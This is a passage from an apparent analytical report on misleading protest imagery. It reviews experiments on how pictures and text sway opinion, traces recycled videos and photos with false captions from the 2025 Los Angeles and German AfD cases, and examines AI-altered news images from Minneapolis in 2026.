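A single score also hides disagreement. If half of the viewers think a picture is very violent and the other half think it is harmless, the average describes neither group. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating such disagreement as error when the subject is political. She used about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 US adults gave to 1,264 political pictures to train a model that predicts which groups will rate a picture more favourably.

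Sirotkina then reanalysed the violence scores from 2017. Her model predicted that Republicans and conservatives would view the pictures with higher scores more favourably. The scores were therefore related to the politics of the people likely to favour a picture, even though they seemed to describe only its content.

The model predicts how favourably people will rate a picture, not how violent they will think it is, so this does not mean that Republicans see more violence than Democrats in the same photograph. Democrats and Republicans could agree that a picture of police charging a crowd is violent, while Republicans rate it more favourably because they approve of the police action or because it fits their view of the protesters. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask members of both parties to rate the violence in the same pictures.

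Other experiments give more direct evidence that judgements of violence depend on who is watching and who is protesting. According to White and colleagues, Hsiao and Radnitz found in 2021 that people perceive more violence in protests by supporters of the other party. Manekin and Mitts found, also in 2021, that people see nonviolent resistance by ethnic minorities as more violent than identical resistance by ethnic majorities. The party differences that Gasparyan and Sirotkina found in reactions to immigration pictures are consistent with these findings.

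If party affects violence ratings in the same way, an average score will depend on who gave the ratings. A group of annotators with many Democrats could rank the same protests differently from a group with many Republicans, and a researcher who used only the averages would not notice.

### When the text matters more

Powell and colleagues compared the effects of pictures and text by showing them separately and together. They recruited 1,082 American adults and chose the conflict in the Central African Republic because few Americans knew much about it. The pictures showed either victims, which emphasised an obligation to help, or armed militants, which emphasised the risks of intervening. They also used articles of about 280 words that emphasised either the obligation or the risks, and a shorter neutral article.

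Among people who saw only a picture, support for military intervention averaged 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 for those who saw the victims and 4.09 for those who saw the militants. Among people who read only an article, support averaged 4.66 for the obligation version and 4.57 for the risk version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The article did affect people who knew more about the conflict.

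This fits the common idea that pictures are more powerful than words, but more than 110 people saw each picture alone while fewer than 60 read each article alone, so an effect of the text would have been harder to detect. Powell and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the effects of pictures and text only for what people intended to do, such as donating or protesting.

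When people saw an article and a picture together, however, their support for intervention depended on the text, averaging 4.66 with the obligation article and 4.43 with the risk article. The picture had no detectable effect on their support. It did affect their willingness to donate, which averaged 2.92 among those who saw the victims and 2.60 among those who saw the militants, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

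Powell and colleagues conclude that text influences opinions, while pictures influence what people intend to do. Their evidence for this effect of pictures is mostly about donations. When they averaged answers about discussing the conflict, donating, signing a petition and protesting, the difference between the pictures was not statistically significant.

Emotion may partly explain this. In the groups that saw only a picture, people who saw the victims felt more sympathy, and those who felt more sympathy were more supportive of intervention. An article gives readers other things to consider, such as who is fighting and what soldiers could achieve. These probably matter more to a judgement about policy than to an impulse to give money.

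The amount of text may explain why Caprini found an effect on opinion where Powell and colleagues did not. Caprini's participants saw a headline and a few neutral lines, while Powell's had at least 30 seconds with an article. Powell and colleagues also cite an experiment on the Iraq war by Pfau and colleagues, in which pictures with just a caption slightly reduced support for the US presence, compared with pictures beside a full article or an article alone. The experiments used different topics and pictures, so the comparison is only suggestive. If text does weaken a picture's effect, pictures would have the most influence on people who scroll past the preview without opening the article.

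### From survey answers to actions

However, people scrolling through a feed may not look at a picture for long. Powell and colleagues kept a picture on the screen for 10 seconds when it appeared alone. Caprini let people move at their own speed but discarded answers from anyone who spent less than five seconds on a preview. This was reasonable, since people who barely saw the picture could not show its effect, but it means her estimates apply to people who paid some attention. The average effect of a picture in a busy feed is probably smaller.

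All three experiments with detailed results also measured opinions right after people saw the pictures. A shift of a few points might disappear by the next day, or last if similar pictures kept appearing. In ordinary life, people see competing pictures of the same event, hear from friends who were there, and choose which outlets to follow. An experiment with one picture removes all of this to isolate the picture's effect.

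Most of this research also asks what people would do instead of observing what they do. People can say on a survey that they would attend a protest without giving up an afternoon or taking the risks that attending may involve. The same applies to experiments on social media engagement, such as Mourão and Brown's, which asked whether people would read, like, share or comment on a story.

A few German studies have examined what makes people willing to join protests. *Still images—Moving people?* (Panke, Geise and Heck, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that showed 143 people news pictures of protests and measured their willingness to take part. *From news images to action*, which also had 143 participants, used eye tracking to record where people looked and for how long. Longer viewing was associated with stronger emotions, both pleasant (such as fascination) and unpleasant (such as anger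 and shame), and these were associated with greater willingness to take part.

People who already care about a cause may look longer at pictures of it and be more willing to join because of that interest. The link between looking time and willingness to join therefore doesn't establish that a striking picture mobilises people by holding their attention. The two papers may also describe the same 143 people, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

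Casas and Webb Williams found in 2019 that enthusiasm encouraged people to share pictures of Black Lives Matter protests. Sirotkina's reanalysis of that work also found a link between emotion and engagement, but it varied with the audience a picture appealed to. Enthusiasm increased engagement more steeply for pictures that her model predicted would appeal more to Democratic women than to Republican men. For pictures predicted to appeal more to Republican men, fear and disgust were associated with much higher engagement.

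## Old and unrelated pictures with new captions

A recycled image is an old or unrelated picture with a false caption. Making one takes no special skill or software. The picture can be of anything, whereas an editor who wants a slanted picture of a march has to choose from pictures of that march.

Viewers can't identify a recycled image by looking for signs of fakery, because the image itself is real. A video of a burning police car, for example, can be authentic while its caption gives a false date, city or culprit. According to research cited in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), people find a false claim more credible with a picture than in text alone. Written rebuttals make the claim less credible but don't remove the picture's effect.

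The original context would often show whether a new caption is true, but it gets lost. A broadcaster's upload comes with a date, a channel name and a description. Anyone who downloads the video and reposts it can leave these out, and the next person to share it has only the new caption to go on. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large study of fact-checks, points out that screenshots have a similar effect, because a screenshot of a post stays the same after the author corrects the original or the platform acts against it. The study also found that most pictures with a false context had the false claim written on the picture itself, so people who shared them passed on the claim without having to type it.

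### Los Angeles, June 2025

Protests began in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025, after Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents raided workplaces and arrested 44 people. President Trump ordered in the National Guard the next day. *Fact-checking misinformation about the Los Angeles protests* (Ramirez Uribe, 2025) reports that many of the demonstrations were peaceful, but that violence also broke out and police arrested hundreds of people. People shared unrelated pictures even though there were plenty of genuine ones of both the peaceful and the violent scenes.

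The best known was a video of burning police cars that the actor James Woods posted on X on 8 June. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas shared it with the words "this… is… not… peaceful". Tuquero (2025), in *A video of a burning police car in Los Angeles*, traced it with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. The local television station KNBC had uploaded it on 30 May 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. KNBC's caption, which read in part, "Police vehicles are on fire, as protests continue in the LA area," was accurate, but without the date it would have misled people five years later.

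The old video made the protests look more violent than they were, though there was real violence that Sunday. Lyngaas and Stelter (2025) reported in *Social media algorithms boost L.A. protest misinformation in ‘combustible’ environment* that vandals damaged several police cars and set self-driving cars on fire. Someone who saw the video alongside genuine pictures of the burning self-driving cars would have thought such attacks were more common than they were.

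Full Fact's *Old video shared with claims it shows recent US anti-immigration enforcement protests* also quotes a caption that blamed ICE, the police and the National Guard, rather than the protesters, for provoking an unnecessary confrontation. Both captions gave the same false date and exaggerated the violence, but they blamed different sides. Some posts combined the old video with a clip that did appear to come from the 2025 protests, in which a protester jumps onto a van before someone tackles him. Viewers who recognised that clip would have had some reason to trust the old video too.

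Two other videos had nothing to do with any protest. In one, people pour petrol over a Jeep, which then explodes. A post on X with nearly 2.8 million views called the people "Illegal Aliens", although a video cannot show anyone's immigration status. DW's *Fake news surrounding Los Angeles protests* (2025) traced the clip through a watermark to an Instagram account that had posted it on 9 March 2024. The clip showed a "street takeover", an illegal gathering where people show off their cars and driving. The other video supposedly showed "lawless rioters" attacking a Los Angeles shop owner. Duke (2025), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lawless Rioters' Attacking Los Angeles Shop Owner*, found that it showed a convenience store in Anaheim, about 23 miles from downtown Los Angeles, on 6 October 2024.

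Woods also posted a photograph of pallets of bricks on an empty street, with a sarcastic remark that the protests weren't organised. He implied that someone had left the bricks for protesters to throw, which made the protests look organised and their violence planned. The post had 4.2 million views within three days, according to Komar's *Out-of-Context Images Cited as Proof that Agitators Left Bricks for Protesters*, and a host on the television channel Newsmax showed it on air.

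*Photo Of Bricks Was NOT Taken In Los Angeles During Protests* (Malashenko, 2025) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories matched the street in the photo to a waterfront in West New York, New Jersey, about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles. A reporter went there on 9 June and found the bricks still in place, near workers who seemed to be repairing a facade. The photo was probably recent, so checking its date alone would not have shown that the caption was wrong about the place and the purpose of the bricks.

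Another account said a second photograph showed pallets of bricks ordered by "Soros funded organizations", but the picture came from the website of a Malaysian building supplier. The same rumour had circulated during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and again in 2021 and 2022, according to CBS News' *Fake videos and conspiracies fuel falsehoods about Los Angeles protests*. Bricks are easy to find near building sites in any city, so anyone reviving the rumour has plenty of pictures to choose from.

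Some recycled images favoured the protesters. A TikTok video of 9 June shows a large crowd of football supporters raising their fists to drums and chanting "We are Los Angeles!", under a sticker reading "ICE Out of LA!" Moore (2025), in *Video shows Los Angeles Football Club fans in May, not LA protesters*, used a reverse image search to find the original on the club's Facebook page, dated 18 May, the day of a match against the LA Galaxy. The video made the protests look more popular and fitted the solidarity frame, unlike the videos of the police cars, the Jeep and the shop attack, which fitted the riot frame.

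A post claimed that a clip showed protesters firing at National Guard jets, which made the protests look like an armed uprising. The clip was a recording of a video game, which CBS News identified as the military simulation Arma 3 without explaining how. It was not strictly a recycled image, since no camera had filmed the scene, but the post used the same method of putting a new caption on an existing recording.

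Wise (2025), in *Video game footage passed off as Iran-Israel conflict*, reports that experts recognised other Arma 3 footage, which people shared as scenes of war the same month, by its visual anomalies and incorrect military equipment. Game clips are easy to reuse because they contain few clues to a particular place or date. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Fighter Jets Involved In Real Dogfight*, found one that people had presented in May 2025 as a battle between India and Pakistan and in February 2026 as US jets fighting over Iran.

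Other clips exaggerated the government's response instead of the protest. A video captioned "Marines have arrived in Los Angeles!" showed a unit coming home to its families at Camp Pendleton, about 100 miles to the south. PolitiFact found that a nonprofit had uploaded it on 4 June, before the protests began. Lazor (2025), in *TikTok user recorded video of helicopter sweeping downtown LA days before protests*, checked a clip of an attack helicopter among Los Angeles skyscrapers. The location was correct, but the clip was recorded days before the protests, so the helicopter was not responding to them.

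Later that month, people reused a genuine video of the Los Angeles unrest that showed attacks on police vehicles downtown on 8 June. Factly, an Indian fact-checking organisation, found it in posts about Americans protesting against the 22 June US strikes on Iran.

### Borrowed crowds

In January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election, TikTok videos appeared to show enormous marches for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). One had over three million views and mentioned 100,000 people in Hamburg. Correctiv's *Wrong soundtrack* (2025) found the same recording, which showed a march against the far right, in a January 2024 post by the local branch of Fridays for Future, a climate movement. Another clip, labelled "AfD Demo Berlin", came from a Berlin protest in January 2024 where some of the crowd chanted "All of Berlin hates the AfD".

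Whoever made these versions replaced the sound as well as the caption. Viewers heard a crowd chanting "East, East, East Germany", which suits a party whose strongholds are in the east. Correctiv thought the chant probably came from supporters of the football club Dynamo Dresden. Euronews' *Fake TikTok videos show hundreds of thousands marching for AfD in Germany* (2025) used detection software and concluded that the chant was AI-generated. In either case, the chant had been added to real footage. One video still had an English caption saying that over 100,000 people had demonstrated against the AfD.

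Euronews also reports that the AfD had drawn 3,500 people to a memorial rally in Magdeburg in December and 4,500 to a campaign event in Halle in January. The recycled pictures of marches therefore made its public support look many times larger than any crowd it had gathered in one place. A video from the same wave of protests had also circulated as footage of a US college campus. GADMO's *Clip shows rally against far-right party in Germany, not pro-Palestinian protest* traced it to a rally against the AfD in Hamburg, which about 50,000 people had attended.

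Something similar happened after a far-right rally in London in September 2025 that drew up to 150,000 people. Posts claimed that comparable protests were spreading across Europe. Jones (2025), in *Unrelated and AI-generated images used to suggest far-right protests are spreading*, checked three of the videos:

| What posts said the video showed | What it showed |
|---|---|
| As many as a million Poles protesting against migration and the "leftist elite" | Independence day celebrations in Warsaw, November 2023 |
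| A "reawakening of Europe" in the Spanish city of Pamplona | The annual San Fermín festival |
| Protesters in Hamburg shouting anti-migrant chants | Hamburg football fans before a derby match on 29 August 2025 |

These false claims also exaggerated real protests. The Polish far-right party Konfederacja had organised anti-migration rallies in about 80 towns and cities that July, but none drew a crowd like London's. One picture of a packed avenue gives a stronger impression of a mass movement than a list of 80 small rallies would.

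Football fans appear in both the Los Angeles and the Hamburg videos, probably because they march in large groups, wave flags and chant, as protesters do. A viewer who can't read the scarves may be unable to tell the fans from protesters.

### Lies and honest mistakes

A person who shares a recycled image may know that the caption is false, believe it, or not care. Darren Linvill, who researches disinformation at Clemson University, told CBS News that some people spread old content to advance an agenda, but that "most often" those sharing it have misunderstood its context. Linvill added in The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* that people tend to repost whatever confirms what they already believe. Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, put more emphasis on people exploiting the confusion for political purposes. Renée DiResta,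 a Georgetown University researcher, told Lyngaas and Stelter that people reuse sensational old footage for political or financial ends.

These views are compatible, because most of the original captions could be lies even if most of the thousands of people who repeat them are sincere. Someone who took a photograph from a Malaysian company's website could hardly have believed that it showed bricks near an ICE facility, but someone who saw the finished post could easily believe it. Linvill's "most often" is an expert's judgement, not the result of a count.

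Large studies don't settle the question either. Dufour and colleagues didn't record intent. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, left it out of their classification because nobody can judge it reliably from a post's content.

Other evidence sometimes helps show whether people meant to mislead. Replacing a crowd's chant takes deliberate work, so whoever did this to the German videos can hardly have misunderstood them. But the people who posted them in 2025 may not have altered them, since the Berlin recording had already circulated with a false soundtrack a year earlier. When Correctiv contacted the two accounts behind the videos, both deleted all their content and sent identical messages saying they had not meant to spread false information. The identical messages suggest that one person ran both accounts, but do not show whether the denial was true. Cruz deleted the video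 of the police cars after X added a correction. That fits an honest mistake, but someone who had known the truth might also have deleted it to avoid embarrassment.

State media more clearly have an agenda. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a US think tank, found that Russian state-affiliated accounts tried to depict the Los Angeles protesters as violent, sometimes with falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The Russian outlet Sputnik circulated the photograph of the New Jersey bricks. This shows a consistent purpose, but not that everyone involved knew the bricks were in New Jersey.

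A picture can also mislead without anyone lying or making a mistake about it. Lyngaas and Stelter reported that social media algorithms were showing people days-old posts about Los Angeles, which made the unrest seem continuous. A truthful post about a fire on Sunday can look like news of another fire to someone who sees it on Tuesday. People also wrongly dismissed authentic photographs of National Guard soldiers asleep on a floor as old.

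### How common recycled images are

Dufour and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, carried out the largest count, which ended in November 2023. Trained raters classified the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks. In the study's most recent data, about 80% of the false claims relied on pictures, video or audio. The most common way of misleading people with images was to present them in a false context, in every period with enough data. This was more common than writing false claims as text in an image or changing the picture itself, a category that included fully AI-generated pictures. AI-generated pictures were rare until the spring of 2023, then increased quickly.

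*COVE* (2025), citing the same research, reports that out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023. This category is slightly broader than recycled images, since it also includes, for example, a picture of the right event with a caption that names the wrong person.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (September 2026) still calls out-of-context images the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle, but it bases this on earlier work rather than a new count.

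Borenstein and colleagues collected a newer set of 26,979 X posts with images, dating from January 2021 to January 2026. Each post had a Community Note, a short correction that X users write and rate. The researchers had an AI model classify what part, if any, each picture played in misleading people. The most common category, with over 7,000 posts, was "slanted", which includes exaggeration, one-sided pictures and scientific errors. The second was "decorative", for pictures that played no part in the deception, and the third was "mismatch", which covers pictures of the wrong person, time, place or event.

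This does not show that recycled images have become less important. When the team applied the same method to 3,629 professional fact-checks from 2022 and 2023, mismatched pictures were the most common type. The two collections differ in age and in who chose the posts. Volunteers on X correct many things that a professional might ignore, such as false sports statistics. Mismatched pictures were more common in posts about conflict than in posts overall. The researchers' examples are about wars, but protests create the same demand for dramatic pictures of events that few people have seen in person.

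The categories are also hard to apply consistently. When two of the researchers classified the same posts independently, they agreed on the main method of deception 65% of the time. In a separate check, they accepted 79% of the model's labels.

Neither collection is a sample of what people see. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they may favour recycled images because an older copy of a picture is conclusive evidence. Their interests also change. Dufour and colleagues found that the number of fact-checks per AI-generated picture rose sharply in early 2023, when an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back. They think fact-checks roughly reflect the misinformation that matters most, but acknowledge that their results describe only claims that someone checked, and only in English.

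Community Notes have similar gaps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found dozens of X posts with conspiracy theories about who was behind the Los Angeles protests. Many had over a million views, but only a handful had notes.

Counting fact-checks also gives a video with three million views the same weight as one with 300, and leaves out accurate pictures. Suppose someone sees 1,000 pictures of a protest, ten of which are false. If four of those ten are recycled, recycled images make up 40% of the false pictures but 0.4% of all the pictures that person saw. Fact-checks can provide a rough estimate of the 40%, but not of how many of the 1,000 pictures are false.

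## Real news pictures altered with AI

An AI-altered image usually comes from the event in its caption, unlike a recycled image, so confirming the place and date won't reveal the alteration. Most of what it shows may be accurate, but viewers can't tell from the picture alone which parts came from the camera.

### How a model edits a photograph

To make a calm marcher in a photograph look furious, someone can upload the photograph to an AI image editor and type "make the man in the red coat shout". In one common method, the software first separates the area to change from the area to keep. The user can mark the man's face by hand, or the software can use the instruction to find it.

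The model then uses diffusion, as it would for a whole picture, to turn random noise in the marked area into a shouting face. Each time the model removes some of the noise, the software restores the original photograph outside the marked area, adding noise to match what remains inside. The model takes these surrounding pixels into account, so the new face fits the man's hair, his collar and the direction of the light. Finally, the software blends the edges.

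When people paste in a face by hand, they often leave a visible edge or shadows on the wrong side. An edit that blends in with the rest of the picture lacks these clues, so matching lighting on the man's shouting face isn't evidence that he shouted.

Other tools redraw the whole photograph. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* explains that models such as ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana use the uploaded picture and the text together as a prompt for a new picture. The result is usually close to the original, but the model may have changed details that the user never mentioned.

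### Why enhancing a picture invents detail

Many people who alter news pictures only want to sharpen a blurred image. Enlarging a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, such as a hand in a frame of phone video, to 512 × 512 turns 1,024 pixels into 262,144, or 256 output pixels for every input pixel.

In a simple description of blurring, each input pixel records only the average brightness of a 16 × 16 block in the sharp scene:

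y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₅₆) / 256

The software has y and must supply all 256 values of x, but one equation can't determine 256 unknowns. If y is a medium grey, the whole block could be grey, or half its pixels could be black and half white. There are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ ways to arrange 128 black pixels and 128 white ones. Most look like static, but some look like the edge of a sleeve or the corner of a phone.

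Neighbouring pixels help only if the software assumes something about how pictures usually look. Ordinary resizing software assumes that brightness changes gradually, so it produces a large, soft picture without new objects. Developers train generative models on sharp pictures and blurred copies of them, and the models learn which details usually go with which blur. If a man is holding a small dark object, the blurred patch may fit both a phone and a gun, and the model may draw either, depending on what it has learned and on the user's instruction.

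One way to check an enhanced picture is to shrink it back to its original size. If the result differs from the original, the model has changed something the camera recorded. Even if the two match, the added detail could be wrong, because a phone and a gun can shrink to the same few pixels. Other frames and camera angles provide real information that a single frame lacks.

Two pictures from the Middle East war show how much the effects of AI enhancement can vary. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe a sharp photograph of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The photograph matched an earlier, blurry version, and a video and satellite imagery supported what it showed, but the pilot had only four fingers on each hand. The other picture showed a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq,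 but the fire and the column of smoke were far smaller in the original. Filling in missing detail can't explain that difference, so either the model or the person using it changed the scene itself.

Evangelos Kanoulas, a professor of AI quoted in the same report, warns that enhancement can make a protest look more violent or a crowd look larger. Researchers have tested altered crowd sizes in an experiment.

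Enhancement is even less reliable when something covers the part people want to see. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people used AI to "unmask" the agent. A picture of a mask contains very little information about the face behind it, so the model had to invent the face. According to CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026), one such picture helped lead people to wrongly name the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune as the shooter and target him online. The newspaper identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, whose face did not match the AI-generated one.

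After the shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, a sheriff's office posted an AI-altered picture of the suspect. DW compared it with the FBI's original and found an added watch and an extra person in the background. The watch could have misled people trying to identify the suspect.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Three well-documented cases of altered pictures came from Minneapolis and neighbouring St. Paul later that January. The first involved Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who took part in a protest that disrupted a service at a St. Paul church where an ICE official is a pastor. Federal agents arrested her on 22 January.

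Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest on X at 10:21 a.m. US Eastern time, in which Levy Armstrong had a calm, neutral expression. *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the White House account posted another version at 10:54. In this one, her mouth was open, her brow was furrowed and tears ran down her cheeks. The arresting officer, the background and the blur over the officer's face were the same in both. *Beware*, a commentary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), adds that the altered version darkened her skin.

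The White House had added text calling the protester a "far-left agitator" and accusing her of "orchestrating church riots", but did not indicate that the photograph was altered. AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reported that day that it was unclear whether the editor had used AI or other software. The New York Times later ran both pictures through an AI detector, which found signs of manipulation only in the White House version. The paper was also able to make nearly identical pictures. A test for Google's watermark gave conflicting results.

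The White House account immediately gave the picture a large audience. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search tools and found no earlier copy of the crying version online, which suggests that the White House did not just repost an existing image.

The picture made it look as if Levy Armstrong broke down during her arrest. Her husband's video, more than seven minutes long, shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle. Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she never appears to cry in it. She talks to the agents and objects to one of them recording her. That agent assures her that the recording won't be on Twitter and says, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

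When reporters asked about the altered picture, the White House referred them to a post in which its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote, "The memes will continue." Dorr did not deny the alteration or apologise for it. A week later, the picture was still on X, with a note that someone had altered it to make her look distressed.

Calling the picture a meme implies that viewers were meant to see it as a joke. The White House had earlier posted obviously fake pictures, such as one of President Trump dressed as the pope, and Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame compared such edited images to newspaper political cartoons. But the arrest picture looked like an ordinary photograph. The Republican consultant Zach Henry said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise it as a meme, while their grandparents might not "because it looks real" (Huamani, 2026, *The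 White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). If Henry is right, many viewers would have been misled even if the White House meant it as a joke.

Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that the picture could conceivably prejudice the case because some people might interpret Levy Armstrong's apparent fear as guilt. Ron Kuby, another lawyer, expected that no judge would dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty because of it. The prosecution was still going in November 2026, when her lawyers challenged part of the indictment in a dispute about what she had said in the church.

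### A frame from the shooting of Alex Pretti

On 24 January, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said the agents fired in self-defence after he approached them with a handgun. Pretti had a pistol, which local officials said he was licensed to carry. Roley reports in *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* that videos verified by The New York Times and the investigative group Bellingcat showed that he never drew it.

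One bystander's video shows Pretti falling to his knees as an agent holds a gun close to him. The moment, about 1 minute and 3 seconds into the footage, is dark and blurred. By 25 January, a much sharper version was circulating as a freeze frame. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, compared the two and found that a kneeling agent's head and both hands were missing from the sharper image. Another agent's hand, with a clear wedding ring, appeared where the head should have been, and a boot at the edge of the frame had turned into something like a chunk of ice.

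The object in Pretti's right hand mattered more than any of these errors. Other footage shows it was a phone, but in the enhanced frame it looked enough like a handgun that some people shared the picture as proof he was armed. By the moment shown, an agent had already taken his pistol. The frame therefore falsely supported the government's account on the most disputed point of the shooting.

Others shared the same picture to condemn the agents, and one post suggested it for the cover of *Time*. Raymond Thomas, a retired general, posted it in reply to statements by two Trump administration officials. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, notes that Thomas added no caption, so it is unclear which side he meant the picture to support.

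Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the frame during a Senate speech condemning the shooting. The Congressional Record's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) dates the speech to 28 January. Durbin told senators that Pretti had a camera in his right hand, with "no gun obvious, no effort to resist obvious", and said, "The photo tells the story."

Durbin was right that the object wasn't a gun, but the picture was poor evidence of that. *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that his office told AFP two days later that staff had used a widely circulated picture without realising that someone had "slightly edited" it. The edit was more than slight, since it removed a man's head, though the basic scene was real.

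NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality* reports that the frame had over 9 million views on X, even though it carried a Community Note about the enhancement. Kay Burley, a former Sky News presenter, also shared it, calling it "deeply troubling". When someone said it was AI-generated, she replied, "Words matter. Like the difference between photo and image", according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Her distinction is correct, but people generally take a realistic picture of a news event for a photograph.

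An altered video reached even more people. It showed Pretti's gun going off in the hand of the agent who had taken it. The caption called the video "AI enhanced" and said the shot might have startled the other agents into firing. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) found that AI had added the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks. What appears to be the same video had more than 44 million views on Facebook. At the time, nobody had established whether that agent fired a shot.

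### A more flattering portrait

The original was Pretti's official portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. The copy that circulated online was a photograph of a photograph, so its quality was poor. Someone, still unidentified, ran that copy through an AI model. The new version gave Pretti broader shoulders, a tan and a smaller nose, and turned the embroidered lettering on his shirt into nonsense.

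The US news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, showed the altered portrait on its programme *Deadline: White House* on Monday 26 January and used it as the thumbnail for the segment on YouTube. As the portrait appeared, the host, Nicolle Wallace, was saying that the Trump administration wanted viewers not to believe their "eyes and ears", according to Fox News' *MS NOW changes AI-altered image*. The Daily Mail and International Business Times also ran the altered version.

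MS NOW replaced the thumbnail and added a note to the YouTube video calling the previous picture "an AI-enhanced image". A spokesperson told Snopes that the channel had not known about the alteration when it used the picture.

Critics suspected a political motive. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* reports the podcaster Joe Rogan's claim that "they" made Pretti handsome to make people more sympathetic to him. The conservative host Megyn Kelly did not claim to know who had altered the image, but argued that the change was deliberate. *MS NOW Forced to Take Down ‘AI-Enhanced’ Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), an article on her website, quotes her as saying that a filter might accidentally give someone a tan, but "the shortening of a nose does not happen accidentally".

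Kelly's argument would be reasonable if someone had retouched the portrait by hand, but an AI model that redraws a whole face can change a nose when the user has asked only for a sharper picture. PetaPixel says that such models tend to make people better-looking. The garbled lettering also fits a model redrawing the whole picture better than careful retouching. Someone may still have asked for Pretti to be made more attractive, but the portrait alone can't show that.

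Viewers who trusted the picture would have gotten a false idea of what Pretti looked like, but not of how he died.

### Motives and political direction

Altered pictures from Minneapolis helped both sides. The added tears humiliated a critic of the administration, and the altered portrait flattered a man whose death its critics were mourning. The frame from the shooting helped both people who wanted to blame the agents and people who wanted to blame Pretti. A fake video of Renee Good's car showed AI-generated stickers reading "Antifa Super Soldier" and "I like my ICE crushed". Attempts to unmask the agent who shot her endangered people who had nothing to do with her death.

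The evidence of intent is stronger in the White House case than in the others. The White House account posted a picture in which one woman's expression had been changed, about half an hour after a cabinet member had posted the calm version, and an official defended the post. Durbin's office and MS NOW used pictures that were already circulating, and both acknowledged that the pictures were altered. Both said they hadn't known, which is plausible but hard to verify. The picture Durbin's office used showed a man without a head, and staff who wanted to deceive people would have had little reason to choose it. MS NOW leans left, but other outlets also missed the changes to the portrait it used.

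Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, described one consequence of innocent mistakes in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026). Someone who tells a friend that the Pretti frame is fake may only mean that AI has altered it, but the friend may think they are defending the agents. This could discourage people from correcting pictures that support their own side.

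Some people also enhance pictures just to see what happened, without any clear political aim. After a shooting at a restaurant in Idaho in August 2026, people shared a picture said to show the gunman holding a weapon. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, concluded that the picture was likely altered with AI.

### Wrong facts and changed sympathy

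A practical way to judge an altered picture is to ask which questions about the event it would lead a viewer to answer wrongly.

| Alteration | Question a viewer might answer wrongly |
|---|---|
| Tears on Levy Armstrong's face | Did she break down during her arrest? |
| A sharper object in Pretti's hand | Was he holding a gun when agents shot him? |
| A muzzle flash added to the video | Did his gun go off in an agent's hand? |
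| A larger fire at Erbil | How big was the blaze after the strikes? |
| A more flattering portrait of Pretti | None about the shooting |

A small alteration can matter more than a large one. Changing a few pixels to turn a phone into a gun could change someone's view of whether a shooting was justified, while the missing head is much more obvious but has no bearing on that question.

The added tears falsely show Levy Armstrong crying and influence sympathy for her. Whether she cried has little to do with whether she broke the law, so the picture's main effect was probably on how people felt about her. That effect is hard to predict. Her opponents might enjoy seeing her humiliated, while other viewers might pity her or admire her less for losing her composure.

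The portrait is the clearest case of a picture that could change viewers' sympathy without misrepresenting what happened. Scheirer told AFP that even subtle changes to a person's appearance can make viewers respond more or less favourably. Caprini's experiment with smiling and tense portraits supports this only weakly and did not test changes to attractiveness.

Even without AI, an editor can influence sympathy for a person by choosing a flattering photograph over an unflattering one, but both photographs show how the person looked on camera at some moment. The altered portrait showed a face that Pretti never had, and viewers had no reason to suspect this.

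Some alterations are also easier to correct than others. Noem's post and the husband's video are enough to show that the tears were false. The blurred frame of Pretti can show that the sharper version is unreliable, but not what was in his hand, so people who thought they saw a gun would need to watch the other footage.

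## AI-generated scenes of protests

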